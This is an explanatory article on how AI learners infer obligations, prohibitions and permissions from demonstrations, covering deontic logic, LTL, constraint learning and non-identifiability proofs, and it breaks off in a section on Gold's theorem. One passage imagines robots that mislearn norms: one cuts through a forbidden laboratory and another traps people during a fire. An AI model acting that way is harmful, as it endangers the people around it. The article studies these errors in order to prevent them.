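# Telling obligations, prohibitions and permissions apart in behavioral demonstrations

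## Obligation, prohibition, permission and demonstration

Every group has norms, which are shared rules that make actions obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. An action's status under such a rule is its deontic category. Some norms are written down, and newcomers learn the rest by watching. In learning norms from demonstrations, a learner, usually a computer program, takes a record of what people did and tries to work out what the group requires, forbids and allows.

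*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar rules, describes a new employee's first day at a care home. Nobody has written down where to walk without disturbing the residents, when anyone may change the television channel, or how people line up for snacks. The employee has to learn these rules by watching others and noticing who is reprimanded. A care robot there would face the same task.

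Behavior alone often doesn't show whether people are following a rule. If nobody at a care home switches on the television before noon, there may be a rule against it, or there may be nothing worth watching. If the residents always line up along the window wall, the staff may insist on it, or the residents may want to be near the radiator.

### Three visitors

A smaller case makes the difficulty easier to handle. Three visitors arrive in the lobby of a research building. Each signs a book at the front desk and then walks two minutes down the corridor to a meeting room.

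Three other routes lead to the same room. The route through the laboratory takes only one minute, but it is forbidden to visitors. Visitors may use the courtyard, but it takes three minutes and they dislike it. They may also use the gallery, which takes two minutes and is just as good as the corridor in every respect. Of the things the visitors did, signing the book is obligatory and taking the corridor is merely convenient.

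| Action | Time | What the three visitors did | Real status | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the book | – | All did it | Obligatory | A rule |
| Take the corridor | 2 min | All did it | Allowed, not required | Convenience |
| Cross the laboratory | 1 min | Nobody did it | Forbidden | A rule |
| Cross the courtyard | 3 min | Nobody did it | Allowed, not required | Slower and disliked |
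| Take the gallery | 2 min | Nobody did it | Allowed, not required | Chance |

An observer with the record and a floor plan can fill in the first three columns. The observer wants to know the last two, which the record does not contain.

Three visitors may all skip the gallery by chance, even though it is a perfectly good route. Suppose each visitor is equally likely to choose the corridor or the gallery, regardless of what the others did. Each then skips the gallery with probability 1/2, and all three skip it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, without any rule against the gallery or dislike of it. Ten visitors would all skip it only about once in a thousand times, so a longer record would probably show whether chance was the explanation. It would help little with the courtyard, which people will keep avoiding as long as it is slow and unpleasant, whether or not a rule forbids it.

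### How the categories fit together

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, has a traditional way of relating the categories to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces versions of it back to Ockham and Leibniz. It starts from obligation and gets everything else by negation:

- An action is **forbidden** if it is obligatory not to do it.
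- An action is **permitted** if it is not forbidden, in other words if there is no obligation to leave it undone.
- An action is **optional** if it is permitted to do it and also permitted to omit it.

A ban on entering the laboratory is an obligation to stay out of it, and an obligation to sign the book is a ban on walking past it without signing. Any of the three categories can be used to define the other two. For example, an action is obligatory if omitting it is not permitted.

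"Permitted" has a wider meaning in this scheme than in ordinary speech. Telling a visitor "you may sign the book" suggests that the visitor may also decline. In the logic, signing is permitted because it is not forbidden, even though it is also obligatory. The non-overlapping categories are therefore obligatory, optional and forbidden, and "permitted" covers the first two. The corridor, the courtyard and the gallery are all optional.

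An action's status depends on whether one may do it and whether one may leave it out. If both are allowed, the action is optional. If one may do it but may not leave it out, it is obligatory, and if one may leave it out but may not do it, it is forbidden. If neither were allowed, a person would do wrong either way. The traditional scheme excludes this case by assuming that obligations never conflict. This is an idealization because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people do promise one friend to be somewhere and another friend to stay away. The visitors face no such conflict, so the scheme fits their case. Computer scientists also use the scheme. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on programs that learn by trial and error while respecting norms, sets out the same relations as four equivalences.

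Philosophers agree less about permission. Georg Henrik von Wright, one of the founders of modern deontic logic, accepted that "ought" and "must not" define each other, but he did not think that permission was just the absence of a prohibition. His chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, available from the Gifford Archives, distinguishes two kinds. An action has weak permission if no rule forbids it. It has strong permission if, in addition, some rule or authority permits it. If the building's management has never considered the courtyard, visitors have weak permission to cross it, and a sign reading "visitors welcome" would make the permission strong. A stated freedom of this sort is itself a norm. *Reading the Room* (2026), a paper on how language models deal with norms, counts "one is free to choose what books to read" as a norm, just as it does a ban on blasphemous books.

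Anyone learning from behavior can infer that an observed action was possible, but not that it was permitted, because people break rules. People may also care whether someone does something optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a faculty meeting that a professor is free to skip, though it matters whether the professor goes. The courtyard is also optional, and the visitors have a definite opinion about it.

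### What a demonstration contains

The technical vocabulary for behavior comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn to act by collecting numerical rewards.

A **situation** (the technical literature calls it a "state") is the learner's description of how things are at a given moment, such as "in the lobby, book not yet signed". An **action** is what the person does in that situation. A **demonstration** is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. The first visitor's demonstration might be: in the lobby with the book unsigned, sign; in the lobby with the book signed, enter the corridor; at the end of the corridor, enter the meeting room. The data set consists of three such sequences. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that some methods break the sequences up into one pool of separate situation-action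 pairs.

The same text notes that collecting such pairs requires no access to the demonstrator's decision-making. This is a major practical advantage of demonstrations, since a camera in the lobby is enough to collect them. It is also a problem, because the reason for an action is part of the decision-making that the camera does not record.

A **policy** gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a visitor who has signed the book and is equally happy with the corridor and the gallery has a policy that gives each of them probability 1/2. A policy describes behavior, which need not be based on a norm. A program can copy the visitors' policy perfectly, signing every book and taking every corridor, without containing any information about which of the two is obligatory.

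**Reward** is a number that represents how much the demonstrator wants an outcome, apart from any norm. If each minute of walking subtracts one point from a visitor's reward and the unpleasantness of the courtyard subtracts one more, the reward is −1 for the laboratory, −2 each for the corridor and the gallery, and −4 for the courtyard.

A **constraint** is a limit that removes actions or situations from the demonstrator's choice, whatever their reward. The laboratory route has the best score of the four, but a constraint rules it out. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations. It defines a constraint by giving each action a cost, separate from its reward, and requiring that the expected total cost not exceed a threshold. When the threshold is at its minimum, usually zero,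 the constraint is hard and the costly action never occurs. A higher threshold makes the constraint soft, so the costly action may occur occasionally if the expected total stays within the threshold. The survey also warns that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most of the methods it reviews assume the reward is known.

Constraints and norms are easy to confuse. A flight of stairs constrains a visitor in a wheelchair, but it involves no norm. A norm leaves the forbidden action physically possible, so the laboratory door may well be unlocked. In Li and colleagues' simulated communities, an agent can always carry out a forbidden move. A sanction, meaning a visible response to what someone did, then follows, in this case a red X over the offender. A learner in such a world cannot find out what is permitted by testing which actions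 are possible.

How often people do something is also separate from whether it is obligatory, prohibited or permitted. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), which describes a system that learns norms from sentences, gives every norm one slot for its status and another for its frequency, on a scale from "continuously" to "never". Neither slot determines the other, since people can demand that others stop doing something while still doing it themselves. The visitors' record would be enough to fill in the frequency slot for all five actions, but none of the status slots.

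Finally, **compliant data** are demonstrations in which no norm is broken. The visitors' data are compliant, since all three signed the book and kept out of the laboratory. If the observer knows that the data are compliant, one of the inferences that failed earlier becomes valid: whatever appears in the data must have been permitted. The observer can then conclude that visitors may sign the book and may take the corridor, but not whether they must do either, or what the status is of the three routes that nobody took.

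Researchers often avoid the problem by giving the learner more than examples of compliant behavior. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (2018), a human instructor gives the robot explicit permissions and prohibitions, such as that it may handle all of Blake's possessions except a favorite pencil, and the robot generalizes from them. Li and colleagues include at least one rule-breaker in every learning episode, because compliant behavior can narrow down the candidate norms, but a sanction shows directly that a particular move was forbidden. The visitors' record has no instructor or rule-breaker.

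### Never taken, always taken

A record of this kind raises the question of what status to give actions that nobody ever takes and actions that everybody always takes.

The laboratory, the courtyard and the gallery fall under the first question, each for a different reason. Signing and the corridor fall under the second. The two questions are connected because a visitor has to reach the meeting room somehow, so forbidding the other three routes amounts to making the corridor obligatory. A learner that mistakes avoidance for prohibition will therefore tend to infer false obligations too.

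Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, give the most literal answer to both questions. Their basic method assumes that the people observed follow the norms. It treats whatever people always do on the way to a goal as a potential obligation, and whatever they could have done but avoided as a potential prohibition. On the visitors' record, it would propose that signing and the corridor are obligatory and that the other three routes are forbidden, which is right for two of the five actions. Oren and Meneguzzi call these norms only "potential" and accept that false obligations can come from too few runs, a lack of alternatives, or people simply preferring one option. A learner that assumed there were no rules would be right about three of the five actions but would miss both of the rules that exist.

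Both kinds of error occur in experiments. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), a simulated newcomer watched three experienced agents who shared a set of norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, but it often concluded that there was no duty to clean a dirty river, when the duty existed and was just hard to fulfil. In most cases it also "over-learned", inferring norms that nobody held.

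In the research building, either error could hurt someone. A delivery robot that learned from the visitors' record might conclude that people just happen not to go through the laboratory. When running late, it could cut through the laboratory to save a minute and hit a bench where someone is pouring acid. A more cautious robot, whose job is to lead visitors out of the meeting room in an emergency, might learn that every route except the corridor is forbidden. If the corridor filled with smoke, it would keep everyone in the room even if the gallery and the courtyard were clear.

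## How learned rules record the three categories

A program that learns norms from demonstrations must store them in a notation, and notations differ in which of the three categories they can express. Most can record that signing the book is obligatory and that the laboratory is forbidden. Some can't record permissions, so a robot using one of them can't store that visitors may use the gallery, even if the building's manager tells it directly.

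### Formulas about sequences of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about one sequence of events. Its formulas combine simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as *lab*, which is true while the visitor is in the laboratory. Three patterns are enough for the visitors:

- **G ¬n**, "always not n". The sign ¬ means "not", and G (for "globally") means "at this step and every later one". G ¬lab is the ban on the laboratory.
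- **F n**, "eventually n". F means "at this step or some later one". F sign is the duty to sign the book at some point.
- **G(c → X n)**, "after c, next n". The arrow means "if … then", and X means "at the next step". G(desk → X sign) requires a visitor who is at the front desk to sign straight afterwards.

The first visitor stands at the desk, signs, walks down the corridor and enters the meeting room. LTL formulas apply to infinite sequences, so the last step repeats forever. The visitor is never in the laboratory, so G ¬lab is true. The visitor signs at step two, so F sign is true. G(desk → X sign) is also true, because the visitor is at the desk only at step one, and an if-then statement is true wherever its condition is false.

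A visitor breaks the rule G ¬lab by entering the laboratory. No visitor can break F sign at a particular moment, because someone who hasn't signed yet may still do so. A usable duty therefore needs a time limit, such as the one in G(desk → X sign).

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) adds a weight to each norm, making it a pair ⟨w, φ⟩, where φ is an LTL formula and w is a positive number for the norm's importance. In the paper's example, a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot has four norms: keep all rooms clean (weight 1), don't talk to people while they are speaking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and don't injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). When the robot can't obey all four, it may suspend a norm, with a penalty for each step of the suspension proportional to the norm's weight. Ignoring any discount for later steps, suspending the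 injury norm for one step carries the same penalty as suspending the damage norm for 200.

The visitors' rules might become ⟨5, F sign⟩ and ⟨1,000, G ¬lab⟩. A robot would use these weights to decide which rule to give up first, but they don't show whether a rule is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. Kasenberg and Scheutz use no symbols for obligation or permission and treat every formula as obligatory. A norm with a small weight is therefore still not a permission, though breaking it carries only a small penalty. If the weight could fall to zero, the robot would behave as if the norm weren't there.

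### Why no sequence can break a permission

An LTL formula divides all possible sequences of events into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. This suits obligations and prohibitions, since one visit without a signature violates the duty to sign, and one step into the laboratory violates the ban on entering it.

The permission to take the gallery is different because no visit can break it. A visitor can use it by taking the gallery or leave it unused by taking the corridor. A formula for the permission would therefore have to be true of every possible sequence. One such formula is G(gallery ∨ ¬gallery), where ∨ means "or". It means that at every step, the visitor is in the gallery or isn't. This is useless as a record of the permission, because the same formula with "lab" in place of "gallery" is also true of every sequence.

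Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) write in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that "permissions cannot be violated". If a guard blocks a visitor who is permitted to enter a gallery, the rule broken is the guard's obligation not to interfere. Governatori and colleagues describe a right as a permission for one party that creates an obligation for another.

In plain LTL, then, a permission is recorded only by the absence of a formula forbidding the action. If the stored list consists of G ¬lab and F sign, the gallery has weak permission because some sequences that include it satisfy both formulas. The same is true of the courtyard, and of actions nobody has considered, such as singing in the corridor. The list is the same whether the manager allowed the gallery, forgot about it, or banned it without the learner noticing.

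The underlying problem is that a permission concerns the whole set of acceptable sequences. Taking the gallery is permitted if at least one acceptable sequence includes it, which nobody can check by looking at a single sequence. Some logics, however, can describe several possible futures at once. Computation-tree logic has symbols for "on every path" and "on some path". *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) notes that Normative Temporal Logic replaces these symbols with ones for obligation and permission.

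### An objection from law

A missing formula might be good enough if permissions never did any work of their own. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that in law they do, because one rule can depend on whether another rule permits something. His example is an invented Privacy Act with three provisions:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
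2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

The last provision mentions a permission, so a translation into LTL apparently needs a formula for it. Governatori tries F ("eventually"). In LTL, "eventually" means "not always not", just as "permitted" means "not obligatory not to" in deontic logic. If G ¬personal ("always not personal") is the ban on collecting personal information, F personal looks like the matching permission. The ban on medical information then becomes G ¬personal → G ¬medical.

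Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses the offence of collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, and all agreed without hesitation. Yet every formula in the translation is true, so the company counts as compliant. This happens because the translation treats doing something as equivalent to having permission to do it. Once the company collects personal information, "always not personal" is false, and the ban on collecting medical information lapses.

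Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that this shows a bad translation and not a weakness of LTL. "Permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They sort sequences directly, without any formula for permission. With ∧ for "and", and in slightly shortened form, the fully compliant sequences are those that satisfy

G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)),

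which means that at every step there is a court order or nobody collects either kind of information. They write separate formulas for excused offences and for violations. The company's conduct satisfies the formula for violations, because it collected medical information without an order.

The reply works as far as it goes, and Governatori had himself conceded that the paradox affects one particular translation. But the formulas replace the permission to collect personal information with the word "order". Somebody first had to work out that only a court order gives this permission. If parliament later allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to work it out again and amend each formula. Governatori objects to this kind of solution because people do the legal reasoning beforehand and LTL merely records the result. A learner can describe lawful behavior in LTL, but it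 can't store a permission there as an item that other rules refer to.

### Permission as an exception

A permission can still affect an LTL formula when it overrides a ban. For example, a laboratory might ban visitors but permit them to enter with an escort. Governatori handles such cases by writing the ban as an if-then statement and adding the negation of the permission's condition to the if-part, so G ¬lab becomes G(¬escort → ¬lab). An escorted visitor in the laboratory violates the old formula but not the new one. The permission therefore changes which sequences count as violations, even though no sequence can violate the permission itself.

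Other notations keep the ban and the exception as separate entries. The usual choice is defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands unless a stronger rule defeats it. Governatori and colleagues use it to encode an Australian law on consumer credit. One rule forbids everyone to engage in credit activities, another permits licence holders to do so, and a ranking gives the permission priority.

They also explain why a permission needs its own kind of rule. For example, U-turns may be banned at traffic lights except where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the system encodes the sign as an obligation that outranks the ban, every driver at that light has to turn around. The system instead needs either an explicit permissive rule or a "defeater", a rule that blocks the ban without supporting any conclusion of its own.

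*A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (2021) keeps exceptions separate from norms, because an exception suspends a norm only in particular situations, while deleting the norm would remove it everywhere. It also allows exceptions to exceptions. For example, escorted visitors may enter the laboratory, but not while an experiment is running. *Symplex*, a learning system by Deane and Ray (2025), similarly adds exceptions to constraints it learned earlier.

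This works only for permissions that override a ban. A "visitors welcome" sign on the courtyard door overrides nothing, because no rule closes the courtyard. Adding it to the LTL list changes no formula, so the list doesn't record the difference between strong and weak permission. That difference can matter because, as Governatori and colleagues point out, an explicit permission can keep a future prohibition from applying. If the management later bans visitors from all outdoor areas, the sign might keep the courtyard open, but only a learner that has stored the permission can take it into account.

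### Labels, triggers and deadlines

The most direct way to record the category is to label each rule with it. Oren and Meneguzzi give each norm a label, a context and a condition. The label is O for obligation or F for prohibition (not the F of LTL), the context is a task, and the condition is a subtask or situation that must or must not occur during that task. In their example, a rule against changing planes in London has the label F, the context "travelling from X to Y" and the condition "being in London". Flying from Aberdeen to Paris via London violates this rule, but living in London does not.

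The visitors' rules are written as O(visit): sign, and F(visit): be in the laboratory. The context limits the ban to visits, so it doesn't apply to a chemist who works in the building.

Oren and Meneguzzi's program returns only potential obligations and potential prohibitions, with no label P for permissions. While it runs, it keeps a working set called *notF*, which lists every observed action of compliant people, since those actions can't be forbidden. After the three visits, this set would include the corridor. The program uses the set to remove false prohibitions, but its result doesn't record that the corridor is permitted.

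*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025) uses a separate label for each of the three non-overlapping categories: obligation, prohibition and permission. The system needs explicit permissions because it treats everything as forbidden until it can prove otherwise. A missing entry therefore means that an action is forbidden, whereas a missing formula in LTL means that it is permitted.

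In their system, a prohibition can also be an exception to a permission. In one example, a woman named Karli has told an AI agent that it may share her medical records but must not tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. The agent answers her daughter's question about her health records. It refuses to answer when her husband asks about a particular medicine, because the narrower prohibition overrides the broader permission.

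A label with a task as context still leaves open when a duty begins and when it is too late to fulfil it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give the two kinds of norm different parts:

- A **prohibition** has a set of actions and a forbidden effect. An agent violates it by taking one of the actions and bringing about the effect. For example, an agent must not move to a square if the square contains apples and lies in someone else's territory.
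- An **obligation** has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner's role must have cleaned it within 20 steps.

For the visitors, the prohibition combines the action "go through a door" with the effect "a visitor is in the laboratory", so going through doors is otherwise allowed. The obligation has the trigger "a visitor arrives and the book is unsigned", the goal "the book is signed" and a deadline, such as one minute. The deadline removes the difficulty with "eventually", because an observer can tell that the visitor has broken the rule if the book is still unsigned after a minute.

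Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan find it more natural to write lasting limits as prohibitions and things to achieve as obligations, although negation would turn either kind into the other. Their set of possible norms contains only these two kinds. Permissions don't fit because their general definition makes a norm a function that takes the history of someone's behavior and returns 1 for a violation or 0 for compliance. A permission can't be violated, so it would return 0 for every history, and the permission to use the gallery would be the same function as the permission to use the courtyard.

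### Tables and intervals

A table can hold permissions without difficulty. It has an entry for each combination of situation, task and action, and the learner marks the entry "obligatory" or "permitted". Someone who knew all the rules of the research building would fill it in like this:

| Situation | Task | Action | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the lobby, book unsigned | Reach the meeting room | Sign the book | Obligatory |
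| In the lobby, book signed | Reach the meeting room | Take the corridor | Permitted |
| In the lobby, book signed | Reach the meeting room | Take the gallery | Permitted |
| In the lobby, book signed | Reach the meeting room | Cross the courtyard | Permitted |
| In the lobby, book signed | Reach the meeting room | Cross the laboratory | (none) |

Here prohibitions are the unmarked category. An empty entry could mean that the laboratory is forbidden or that the learner knows nothing about it. The choice between these readings has large effects. In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) tried a table for a simulated pedestrian crossing that permitted the moves law-abiding drivers had made and forbade all others. In about 81 of 216 situations, the table left the car with no permitted move, not even waiting.

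Tables also grow quickly. A table for 20 situations, three tasks and five actions has 300 entries, and none of them applies to a new situation. The single formula G ¬lab applies to every situation, including new ones.

A learned rule can separate "forbidden" from "unknown" by storing a degree of certainty. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle use the labels O, F and P and attach a context and an interval between 0 and 1 to each. The lower end of the interval is the support for the label, and the upper end is 1 minus the support against it. The center is the best estimate, and a narrow interval means plenty of evidence. In their library example, the duty to be quiet has an interval from 0.9 to 1, which is strong support. The duty to talk has an interval from 0 to 0.3, which is strong support for the absence of such a duty. The ban on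 talking has an interval from 0.3 to 0.6, which means the learner has little evidence either way.

With no evidence, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The permission to use the gallery should get this interval after three visits in which nobody went near it. If the observer knows that the visitors obeyed the rules, the permission to take the corridor gets the interval from 1 to 1, which means certainty.

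The labels are still separate entries, so the learner has to enforce any consistency between them. If "permitted" means "not forbidden", an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 for the ban on talking implies an interval from 0.4 (1 − 0.6) to 0.7 (1 − 0.3) for the permission to talk. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* avoids some of this work by treating "permitted" as the set {obligatory, optional}. Evidence can then support the set without supporting either member, as three law-abiding visits do for signing the book.

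Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the labels with intervals on Pepper, a humanoid robot that asked a person yes-or-no questions in various rooms of a university. The notation allows for obligations, but Pepper asked only about permissions, so its table contains only permissions. Talking loudly got an interval from 1 to 1 in the kitchen and from 0 to 0 in the other four kinds of room. The entry for walking in the library is a dash because Pepper never asked about it. A single yes or no could set a new interval to full certainty, so a narrow interval in Pepper's table doesn't indicate much evidence, unlike a narrow interval in Sarathy and colleagues' work.

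### Acceptable next situations

The last notation is a relation that links each situation to the situations that may acceptably follow it, rather than a list of rules. In Sulc's version, a statement is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable next situations, and permitted if it is true in at least one.

After signing, a visitor in the lobby has three acceptable next situations: in the corridor, in the gallery or in the courtyard. The visitor is outside the laboratory in all three, so staying out of it is obligatory and entering it is prohibited. The visitor is in the gallery in one of them, so going there is permitted. Before signing, the only acceptable next situation is one in which the book is signed, so signing is obligatory. All three categories come from the same links, and the learner can store a permission as a link.

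A missing link does more harm here than a missing entry in a list of permissions. If the learner omits the links to the gallery and the courtyard because nobody went there, the corridor is the only acceptable next situation, and taking it becomes obligatory. If the learner omits every link, everything becomes obligatory, since any statement is true in all members of an empty set. Sulc therefore requires every situation to have at least one acceptable successor. This matches traditional deontic logic's assumption that obligations never conflict.

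Links can also have degrees. In Sulc's introductory example, a car waits at a red light. Waiting longer is acceptable to degree 1, driving off once the light is green to degree 0.9, and driving through on red, before training, to degree 0.6. The rule "if the light is red, don't move" then holds only to degree 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, while moving is permitted to degree 0.9. When Sulc requires the rule to hold, training lowers the degree for driving through on red to about 0.03 and leaves the permission to move on green intact. Links that no example or rule affects keep their starting value, so a high degree can mean either that training tested the link and left it high or that training never tested it.

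Governatori's Privacy Act example is a problem here too. Suppose a visitor who strays into the laboratory can make up for it by reporting it at once. If the learner counts "in the laboratory, reporting it" as an acceptable next situation, then being in the laboratory is true in an acceptable situation and so counts as permitted. Governatori conjectures that every logic that defines permission as truth in at least one more or less legal situation has a paradox of this kind. The remedy would be to distinguish fully acceptable situations from merely excused ones, which a single relation doesn't do.

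### The notations compared

| Notation | The visitors' rules | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL formulas, with or without weights | G ¬lab; F sign | Bans and duties, and their order in time; permissions that override a ban, as conditions | All other permissions; the difference between "allowed" and "never considered" |
| Label with a context | F(visit): be in the laboratory; O(visit): sign | The category and the task it belongs to | Permissions, unless there is a label for them |
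| Actions with an effect; trigger, goal and deadline | Go through a door + be in the laboratory; book unsigned + signed + one minute | What starts a duty and when it is too late | Permissions |
| Table of situations, tasks and actions | Lobby, book signed, reach the room: gallery permitted | Duties and permissions, case by case | The difference between "forbidden" and "unknown"; general rules |
| Label with an interval | P(visit), 0 to 1: take the gallery | All three categories, and how much the learner knows | Agreement between the labels, unless the learner enforces it; whether a permission is strong or weak |
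| Acceptable next situations | Book signed → corridor, gallery or courtyard | All three categories, from the same links | Whether anyone has tested a link; whether a permission is strong or weak |

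## Why compliant behavior does not reveal what is forbidden

Some of these notations can represent all three categories, but compliant data don't give a learner enough information to fill them in. If everyone in the record obeys the rules and the observer doesn't know what people like, the observer can't tell whether an action that nobody takes is forbidden, even after watching more people. The proof has two steps and applies to every learner, whatever its method or notation.

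### Changing the rules without changing the behavior

Suppose all visitors have the same fixed options and the same rewards. Some of the options form a forbidden set F. Each visitor takes the option outside F with the highest reward, picking at random if several tie. The observer sees every choice but knows neither the rewards nor F.

Suppose the observer watches an unlimited number of visitors, so that chance doesn't affect the result. About half take the corridor and half take the gallery, and since nobody breaks a rule, both routes must be permitted. Nobody crosses the laboratory or the courtyard. The actual rewards are still −1 for the laboratory, −2 each for the corridor and the gallery, and −4 for the courtyard, and F contains only the laboratory.

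Now suppose F is empty, so the laboratory route is permitted, but its reward is −10 instead of −1, as if visitors couldn't stand the smell. The best available reward is still −2, so visitors still split between the corridor and the gallery. In the same way, any forbidden option can be permitted without changing behavior if its reward is set below that of the options people take.

We can also keep the actual world's rewards and forbid everything that nobody does, which adds the courtyard to F alongside the laboratory. Visitors weren't going to cross the courtyard anyway, so the new ban doesn't change their behavior. The same record therefore fits both "nothing is forbidden" and "everything not done is forbidden".

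A learner can treat each unused route either way, so there is also a world with the rules exactly reversed:

| World | Forbidden | Laboratory | Corridor | Gallery | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Laboratory | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| No rules | Nothing | −10 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Everything not done is forbidden | Laboratory, courtyard | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Reversed | Courtyard | −10 | −2 | −2 | −1 |

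In all four worlds, half the visitors take the corridor and half take the gallery. With n unused options, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of forbidden ones.

In an example from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), demonstrators cross a grid of 25 squares while avoiding a forbidden U-shaped area. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden sets, or about 34 million. One safe demonstration cuts this to 262,144, and four cut it to 256, or 2⁸, because eight squares remain unvisited. Repeating the same four paths would not reduce the number further. The number falls to three if the learner also knows that the demonstrators wanted the shortest path.

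The proof assumes that visitors never make mistakes in pursuing what they want. Researchers often assume instead that people choose each option with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Under that assumption, visitors would occasionally cross a smelly but permitted laboratory, about once in 6,400 visits at a reward of −10 and about once in 140 million at −20. An observer with enough data could tell a mild dislike from a ban, but however long the record is, a strong enough dislike would look just like a ban.

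### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose a learner, who may be in the actual world or in the world without rules, has to decide whether the laboratory is forbidden. Visitors behave identically in both worlds, so any data the learner might receive is equally likely in either.

Suppose visitors behave the same way in the actual world, where an act is forbidden, as they would in a world without rules. Let p be the probability that a learner answers "forbidden" after seeing that behavior. The learner is wrong with probability 1 − p in the actual world and p in the world without rules. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. For example, a learner that always answers "forbidden" is never wrong in the actual world and always wrong in the other, while one that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in both. Observing more visitors does not change this result.

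The data are equally probable in these two worlds, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Observing the visitors should therefore not change a learner's beliefs about which world it is in.

Some guesses are still more sensible than others. A learner might have good reason to think that only one in ten one-minute shortcuts is unpleasant enough for visitors to avoid. Visitors would then be certain to stay out of the laboratory if there is a ban, and would have a 1/10 probability of staying out if there isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of a ban. But that ratio comes from an assumption about what visitors like. If all visitors share the same tastes, seeing a million more of them stay out doesn't change the ratio.

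Programs that learn constraints need a way to choose among the sets of constraints that fit the demonstrations. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call the problem ill-posed and warn that earlier methods often end up forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes another convention, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most probable. This can work when the learner knows the reward. If the reward could be anything, the smallest set is empty, and the learner concludes that there are no rules.

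*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies demonstrators who have different, unknown goals but share limits on expected cost, rather than absolute bans. The learner treats only the demonstrated policies and mixtures of them as safe. The paper proves that it can't safely go further, because for any policy outside this set, some combination of rewards and limits makes every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. This resembles the step in which F expands to include everything nobody does. A learner that must never break a rule has to act as if all of that were forbidden, even though some of it is probably permitted.

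### Forbidding one route or requiring the other

The proof also applies to obligations, because a duty to sign the book is a ban on walking past it without signing. If the ban is lifted but walking past without signing has a very low reward, perhaps because visitors like leaving their names, everybody still signs.

Obligations also bring a different ambiguity, which remains even if the learner knows that a rule exists. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, illustrate it with a traveler who wants to get from a to d. There are only two routes:

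- a → b → d
- a → c → d

Forbidding the traveler to go to b after a has "precisely the same effect" as requiring the traveler to go to c after a. Under either rule, the only legal route is through c, so the behavior of compliant travelers does not show which rule they are following.

Even violations don't help distinguish the two rules in this graph, because a traveler who goes through b breaks both the ban on b and the duty to go to c at the same step. A rebuke at b therefore fits both equally well. Cranefield and colleagues' program calculates the odds of each candidate norm against the hypothesis that there are no norms, then updates them using the routes people take and the sanctions they receive. The odds of the two rules start equal and always stay equal. Sanctions could still show that people aren't just avoiding b out of dislike.

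If somebody opens a third route, from a through e to d, the ban on b lets travelers use it, but the duty to go to c does not. Until then, the difference between the two rules has no effect on travelers. By contrast, it already matters whether the laboratory is forbidden or only disliked, because a visitor who crosses it does something wrong only if it is forbidden.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved a similar result about language, that no learner can master certain collections of languages from correct sentences alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the proof and its assumptions. A language is treated as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of correct sentences from one language, and every sentence of that language appears at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is. It succeeds if it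 eventually guesses correctly and never changes its guess again.

Permitted actions can take the place of correct sentences. Suppose a club has a rule about how many guests a member may bring. The limit could be any number, or there could be no limit. Members obey the rule and eventually bring every permitted number of guests.

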